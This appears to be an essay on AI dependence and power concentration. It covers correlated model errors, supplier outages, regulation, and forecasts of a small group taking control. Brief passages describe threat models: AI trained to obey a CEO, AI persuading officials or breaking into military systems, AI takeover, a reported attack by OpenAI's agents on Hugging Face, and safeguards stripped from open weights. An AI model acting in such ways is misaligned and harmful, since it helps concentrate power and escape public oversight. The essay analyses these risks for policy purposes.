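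The strongest criticism of this research, made by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, is that models can make the same errors because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two students who have never met take a test with 80 easy questions and 20 very hard ones, and both get only the hard ones wrong. Each has an error rate of 20 per cent, so if their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about four questions. They are both wrong on 20, but only because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of questions and the appeal of particular wrong answers, the excess agreement in Kim's first set of data shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Some excess agreement remained in the second set, where models grouped by developer.

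Jo and colleagues add that the correction can hide real similarity. If every model in a test has learned from much the same data, a question may count as "hard" only because such models get it wrong. They found no excess agreement among OpenAI's models when they analyzed those alone, but they found some after adding models from other companies.

When two models miss the same tumour, the harm to the patient is the same whatever the cause, but the fix depends on why they both missed it. If the scan was hard to read, the hospital needs a better scan or a better model. If the models share a blind spot, a radiologist or a model with very different training might have seen the tumour.

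Shared errors could also weaken checks on power. A parliament that uses a model to audit a ministry's decisions might miss the mistakes that the ministry's own model makes. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent under random ranking. That comparison is unfair, though, because human recruiters would also agree on many weak candidates, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that shared algorithms raise the risk of total exclusion.

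### Three outages in 2025

Models that give different answers can still go offline at the same time. Three large failures in 2025 had different causes, none of them an attack.

| Date | Supplier | Length | What went wrong | What failed with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 June | OpenAI | More than 10 hours | A routine update cut servers off from the network | ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models |
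| 20 October | Amazon Web Services | About 15 hours | A fault in an automated system made a database service unreachable | Snapchat, Signal, Fortnite, several British banks |
| 18 November | Cloudflare | About 6 hours, with the worst in the first 3 | An oversized file crashed the software that handles web traffic | X, ChatGPT, Claude |

Recovery depended almost entirely on the suppliers' engineers, and most customers could only wait. Amazon repaired the original fault in about three hours, but other Amazon services that relied on the database had failed by then, and restoring them took most of the day. A company in London could depend on a data centre in Virginia without having chosen to, because one of its suppliers relied on it.

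The Cloudflare failure is the most instructive for anyone who uses two AI suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but both used Cloudflare to carry traffic to their websites, so a customer who switched from ChatGPT to Claude that morning may have found both unavailable.

These cases show that many users depend on the same suppliers and that their services can fail at the same time, but not that society has become less resilient. Services came back within a day, and a 15-hour outage mostly tests whether people can wait for the system, not whether they can work without it. To detect a decline in resilience, researchers would need to record over several years how much essential work continues during outages and how quickly the rest resumes. Neither the outages nor the studies of variety and skill provide this kind of evidence, which is needed to support the accumulative hypothesis that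 small disruptions wear society down.

### Second suppliers

A second supplier protects a customer better against outages than against mistakes. If each of two suppliers is unavailable for 0.5 per cent of the time, a customer with only one loses about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if they share a network provider that is down for 0.1 per cent of the time, a customer using both still loses at least 8.7 hours a year. Customers should therefore ask what each supplier depends on.

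For mistakes, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that explains why a second model achieves so little. If each of two models wrongly accepts a share *p* of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they both accept

p² + ρp(1 − p)

of them. With *p* at 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families lowers the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, which in this example reduces the shared mistakes to 3.3 per cent. If the second model had an error rate of 15 per cent instead of 10, that would more than cancel the benefit. In their tests of 15 models, mixing families changed the rate of shared mistakes by less than one percentage point, and not always for the better.

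*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a different company name or architecture is weak evidence that two models will fail independently. The cheapest sensible check is to test both on the same few hundred real cases before paying for the second. A customer who mainly wants protection against outages can keep the second supplier on standby for little in fees. The larger burden is the staff time needed to test it regularly, because a backup that nobody has tried for a year may not work when needed.

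### Manual fallback and practice without AI

People can take over from AI only if enough of them are still employed. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. If a hospital then cut its reading staff by the same 44 per cent, the remaining staff would need about 1.8 times as long as the full staff to read the same scans without AI. Patients could wait out a one-day outage, but after a month the backlog would be nearly two weeks of normal work. Keeping all the staff would prevent this but give up most of the financial saving. As a compromise, a hospital could move some of them to other duties and recall them in an emergency, if they kept up their skills.

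People can try to keep up their skills by working without AI from time to time, but this can worsen results while they practise. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by 14.4 percentage points, as in the randomised trial, and doctors switch it off for 100 of 1,000 colonoscopies. They would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients. Even if this practice fully prevented the six-point decline seen in Poland, the preserved skill would help fewer than one patient if the AI were unavailable for another 10. On these assumptions, practising on patients prevents more missed adenomas than it causes only if the AI is unavailable more than about a quarter of the time.

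The experienced Norwegian doctors, by contrast, would lose little by practising without AI, because it did not measurably improve their results. They also showed no decline for practice to prevent. None of the colonoscopy studies tested whether occasional practice preserves skill. Recorded examinations could be a better place to start, because missing a growth on a recording harms nobody. A hospital could also use them to measure every doctor's unaided performance each year and act on a decline before an outage exposed it.

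### Supervision of critical suppliers

Regulators can inspect a supplier's internal systems, which customers can't do. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to manage the risk that a technology supplier fails. In November 2025 the EU's financial regulators named 19 suppliers as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and fine any that refuse to cooperate up to 1 per cent of their average daily worldwide revenue per day, for up to six months. For a supplier with revenue of $100 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months.

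It is too early to know whether this supervision makes outages rarer. A regulator could ask for cheap improvements that the three outages suggest, such as trying every update on a small part of the network first. The strongest sanction, which is for national authorities to tell banks to stop using a supplier as a last resort, may be hard to use. If the banks have no other supplier, the order would cause the disruption that the law is meant to prevent. Supervision is therefore more credible when customers already have a second supplier that works.

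The act covers only finance. A hospital or tax office that depends on the same companies benefits if regulators force a general improvement, but has no similar protection. Extending such supervision to AI suppliers would cost governments much less than building their own models. It would also give regulators detailed knowledge of the systems that other parts of the state depend on, and some influence over them, so courts and legislatures would need to be able to check how regulators use that knowledge and influence.

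## Forecasts and simulations: how likely extreme concentration is

Outages, court cases and market shares each provide evidence about one step towards extreme concentration of power. Estimating how likely the whole sequence is requires guessing about steps that nobody has observed and combining those guesses. Two attempts from 2026 produced alarming results, one mainly through judgement and the other through a simulation.

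### A forecast of 23 per cent

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous article for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

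The overall risk could therefore be lower than 23 per cent. Suppose superintelligence has a 70 per cent chance of arriving this century, and developers then have a 60 per cent chance of solving alignment. With these invented figures, the forecast adds 0.7 × 0.6 × 23 ≈ 10 percentage points to the overall risk. A complete estimate would also include cases where a small group takes control with weaker AI, or with AI that obeys it only most of the time.

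Most of the risk comes from routes that include a head of government. In one of the two largest, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company have a combined probability of about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. According to nonplus, company leaders acting alone are less likely to succeed because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

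*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a recent case that supports this reasoning. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, so one department was able to stop the company from selling its best products.

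A company would also need a long time to get its way through wealth alone. 80,000 Hours describes a route called outgrowing the world, in which a company or country with a monopoly on advanced AI becomes richer than everyone else combined. If a company began with 1 per cent of world output and grew by 50 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 5 per cent, its output would take about 13 years to match everyone else's. The company's government could tax it, break it up or seize it at any point in that time.

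The government's advantage might disappear if AI improved much faster than that. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that police and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI. If one company's system became far better than all others, the state could defend itself against that company only by using the company's own AI, which might have been trained to obey the company's chief executive. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons. Cotra thinks a lead of a few months could be enough if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

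The 8 per cent figure depends on whether a government would notice a decisive lead in time to act. Designing a weapon might take an advanced AI a few days, but building thousands of them takes factories, materials and electricity, which are hard to hide. A company whose AI could persuade officials or break into military systems would need much less equipment.

### One route as a chain of steps

The route through a democratic leader and an AI company has several steps, all of which must succeed. The chance of the whole route is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The percentages below are invented and do not come from nonplus.

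| Step | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company in a democracy gains a large lead in AI | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| The head of government and the company's leader try to seize power together | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Courts, legislators, staff and soldiers fail to stop them | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Other countries cannot stop them from extending their control abroad | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| They make their position hard to reverse | 60% | 70% | 80% |
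| Chance of the whole route | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.6% |

Few people could say with confidence that the chance of such a step is 40 per cent rather than 30 or 50. Yet raising the probability of every step by 10 points nearly triples the result, and lowering it by 10 points cuts the result to about a quarter. Two people who used the higher and lower figures would be 20 points apart on each step, but their estimates for the whole route would differ by a factor of ten.

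Long chains of steps can make a risk look too small, because it is easy to forget that each estimate should assume the earlier steps have already happened. If two people have overcome the courts and the army of a large democracy, their AI is probably very powerful, so other countries are less likely to stop them than they would seem to be today. If the chance that other countries fail to stop them is 70 per cent rather than 40, the result in the middle column rises from 2.0 to 3.5 per cent.

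A forecaster who leaves out a whole route also underestimates the total. But adding routes risks counting the same event twice. For example, a president who takes over an AI company by decree and then uses its models to stage a coup could appear under both nationalisation and coups.

### What judgement-based numbers are good for

The ranges around the forecast are wide, and nonplus describes the figures as a mix of gut estimates and a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can show that someone's beliefs contradict one another, but not which belief is wrong. For example, a person might give the whole route a 20 per cent chance but assign its steps chances that multiply to 2 per cent.

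A weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about 23 per cent of the days given a 23 per cent chance of rain. Nobody can check a single forecast about the whole century this way. If power is still widely spread in 2100, that will be consistent with a forecast of either 23 or 2 per cent for extreme concentration. Researchers could learn more by forecasting earlier steps whose outcomes will be known soon, such as whether a government buys military AI controlled by one person. A good record on such questions would be a reason to take the same forecaster's predictions about longer chains of events more seriously, though it would not prove them right.

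The forecasters are also few and self-selected. *extreme power concentration a map and research directions* says that Forethought, Formation Research and the author's own EuroSafeAI do most of the work on this risk. People usually choose to study a danger because they already think it is serious, so these forecasters' estimates may be too high. The estimates may also be better informed, because the forecasters have thought about the risk more than others have.

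Surveys reach more people, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. 80,000 Hours cites one in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could automate all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance for all human occupations only by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks. Neither question concerned who would control the AI, and the survey predates the models of 2026. A survey on extreme concentration would have to specify how few people would hold how much control, and by what date, because many people who expect the rich to gain influence would not expect 25 people to control the future.

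Even rough numbers can help with decisions. A safeguard that removes a tenth of the risk would lower a 23 per cent risk by 2.3 percentage points and a 2 per cent risk by 0.2 points. If the safeguard has few drawbacks, such as protection for employees who report illegal orders, it is worth having under either estimate. The exact figure matters much more for a measure that would delay useful medicines by ten years.

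Comparisons between routes can be more reliable than the total. If a forecaster overestimates every route's probability by the same factor, heads of government still account for most of the risk. But if the forecaster overrates governments' ability to control companies, the ranking of routes could be wrong.

### A simulation with a deadline of 2027

A 2026 simulation is more pessimistic. Its author puts the chance of a "stable autocracy" within 20 years at 55 to 65 per cent and thinks it can be prevented only until about 2027, but would not be surprised if specific dates were off by three to five years. An online forum rejected the simulation under its rules against AI-written text, but it is still useful for seeing which assumptions lead to such an early deadline.

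It treats the leading AI laboratories roughly as one group and follows five quantities:

- The laboratories' share of power grows with the product of their lead in AI, the value of the labour they replace and their market share. A further multiplier represents AI that speeds up AI research.
- Public awareness rises with visible unemployment, after a delay of 1.5 years.
- Policy follows awareness after another 2.5 years.
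- Capture, the share of a law's effect that lobbying and weak enforcement cancel, rises with the laboratories' power up to a ceiling.
- The net response is the strength of policy multiplied by (1 − capture).

If policy strength is 0.8 and capture is 0.9, the net response is 0.08. If capture is 0.5, the same policy gives 0.4, five times as much. In every scenario the author reports, the net response is below 8 per cent when the laboratories reach 60 per cent of power. The author also writes that the net response can turn negative, but under this formula that would require capture above 100 per cent.

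The laboratories reach 60 per cent of power in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending largely on how fast AI replaces workers. Subtracting the four years of delay from the earliest date gives a deadline of 2027. The full model is more complicated than this subtraction, but the following table shows how sensitive such a deadline is. Its last column replaces the 2.5-year policy delay with six years, the time the author says it took to pass the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890.

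| Laboratories reach 60% of power | Deadline with a four-year delay | Deadline with a 7.5-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2031 | 2027 | mid-2023 |
| 2038 | 2034 | mid-2030 |
| 2041 | 2037 | mid-2033 |

Capture matters more for whether a response works at all. The estimate of capture is based on lobbying figures, such as a sevenfold rise in OpenAI's lobbying spending between 2023 and 2024. Spending can easily rise sevenfold at a company that had barely lobbied before, and the figures don't measure how much of any law's effect the lobbying cancelled.

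Events up to December 2026 give mixed evidence. METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest that the research loop is getting stronger. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as writing that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Amodei also wrote that the pace must slow. rahulxyz replies that the laboratories kept releasing more capable models after saying this, so their promises to slow down are weak evidence that they will.

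The four-year delay looks too long for some responses. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models with an order, and California sued OpenAI four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither action required a new law or a rise in unemployment first. But a government that can act this quickly against a company can also act quickly for its own benefit, and the simulation leaves out that possibility.

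A quick response can also be weak. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. The commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. This resembles the simulated response, which changes little. However, most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed in the general election lost, so the industry's money does not yet overcome political opposition as reliably as high capture would imply.

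None of this supports a deadline as precise as 2027. The estimate of 55 to 65 per cent is also the author's judgement rather than a result of the simulation. The author gives chances for four ways of avoiding the outcome: rivalry between the United States and China (15 per cent), a sudden rise in public awareness (10), physical limits on AI (10) and early reform (15). If these do not overlap, they total 50 per cent, which leaves at most 50 per cent for stable autocracy, below the estimated range.

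The result is also hard to compare with the 23 per cent forecast. In the simulation, an outcome counts as stable autocracy if ten or fewer entities control over 60 per cent of the world's economic power and democratic means cannot reverse it. An entity could be a company with millions of shareholders or a government with many competing factions. Such a world could be very unequal and still be controlled by 25 or more people.

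### Why power might stay distributed

AI might change less than either forecast assumes. One possibility in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is that "not much" happens after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In this scenario, progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, and the effects arrive slowly enough for governments to cope.

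This possibility is different from a general slowdown in AI. In Plateau, one of five scenarios for policymakers in CFG's *The future of AI*, progress levels off by late 2026 for lack of good data and investment. Progress has not levelled off, and METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Power could still stay distributed if several companies advance quickly together, as the leading ones have so far.

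80,000 Hours suggests that future gains in AI performance might come more from letting models compute for longer when they answer, and less from expensive training. A new company could then compete without first paying for an enormous training run. But users who could afford the most computing time would still get the best answers, so the change would help small developers more than poor users.

AI can also make it easier to hold politicians to account. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes citizens using AI agents to check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements, which now takes time and expertise. These checks would help most where elections are competitive.

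Autocrats may find it harder to do without people than they hope. Gunitsky, summarising an article written with the security expert Bruce Schneier, argues that AI seems to free a ruler from choosing between loyal and competent subordinates but makes the ruler depend on a few engineers. Those engineers could delay a warning or hide a threat, and the ruler would lack the technical knowledge to notice. Russia already treats such people as hard to replace. After many left in 2022, it offered technology workers exemptions from conscription and help with their mortgages.

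Officials can also resist being monitored. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began withdrawing it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Most autocracies also cannot build frontier AI. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will run the large data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, so an American export order could interrupt its services.

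These obstacles make an autocrat less secure, but they do not necessarily spread power. If a few engineers help a rival replace the ruler, power remains concentrated in a small group. Reliance on American suppliers likewise shifts some of the ruler's power to the US government rather than to the ruler's subjects. The argument also weakens if AI learns to maintain itself, since the engineers would then be as replaceable as everyone else.

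### Whether concentration would lower other dangers

The strongest argument for accepting some concentration is that competition is dangerous. Cotra considers keeping several AI companies at the same level so that none can overpower the state, but points out that a tighter race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe. That could raise the risk of AI taking control from people altogether. 80,000 Hours adds that if one country held all the power, war between great powers would no longer be possible.

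Another ending to CFG's Plateau scenario, "Decentralised mayhem", illustrates the dangers of spreading AI widely. A company publishes the weights of a powerful model with safeguards against harmful retraining, and a group of researchers removes the safeguards within months. Criminals then use the model to attack small companies and local governments. Governments ban the publication of large models, and small companies have to pay the makers of closed models for protection. Spreading AI without preparing for attacks could in this way make people more dependent on a few suppliers. The scenario is fiction and CFG gives no probability for it, but each step is plausible.

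Whether to accept concentration in exchange for safety depends on how bad each outcome would be. In an invented example, merging all AI projects into one would lower the risk of an AI takeover from 10 to 7 per cent but raise the risk of extreme concentration from 5 to 10 per cent. Since the merger would add five percentage points of concentration risk to remove three of takeover risk, it would be worthwhile only if extreme concentration were less than 60 per cent as bad as an AI takeover.

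Some people would expect it to be much less bad. 80,000 Hours notes that a ruler with vast wealth could let everyone live comfortably, and that a ruler who could never lose power would have less reason to censor or torture opponents. But spite and fanaticism would remain, and nobody could correct such a ruler's mistakes. Introducing its paper on coups, Forethought rates the danger of a small group using AI to seize power as comparable in importance to an AI takeover. On that view, the merger in the example would do more harm than good.

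Some measures can reduce both dangers. Audits for hidden goals in a model can reveal tampering by an executive as well as goals that nobody intended. Cotra favours requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. The sales rule would make it harder to build a secret lead, but it could put a dangerous model on the market before defenders were ready. Training models to obey the law avoids that problem. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance, and that body would have to be independent enough to report a violation by a company its own government relied on.
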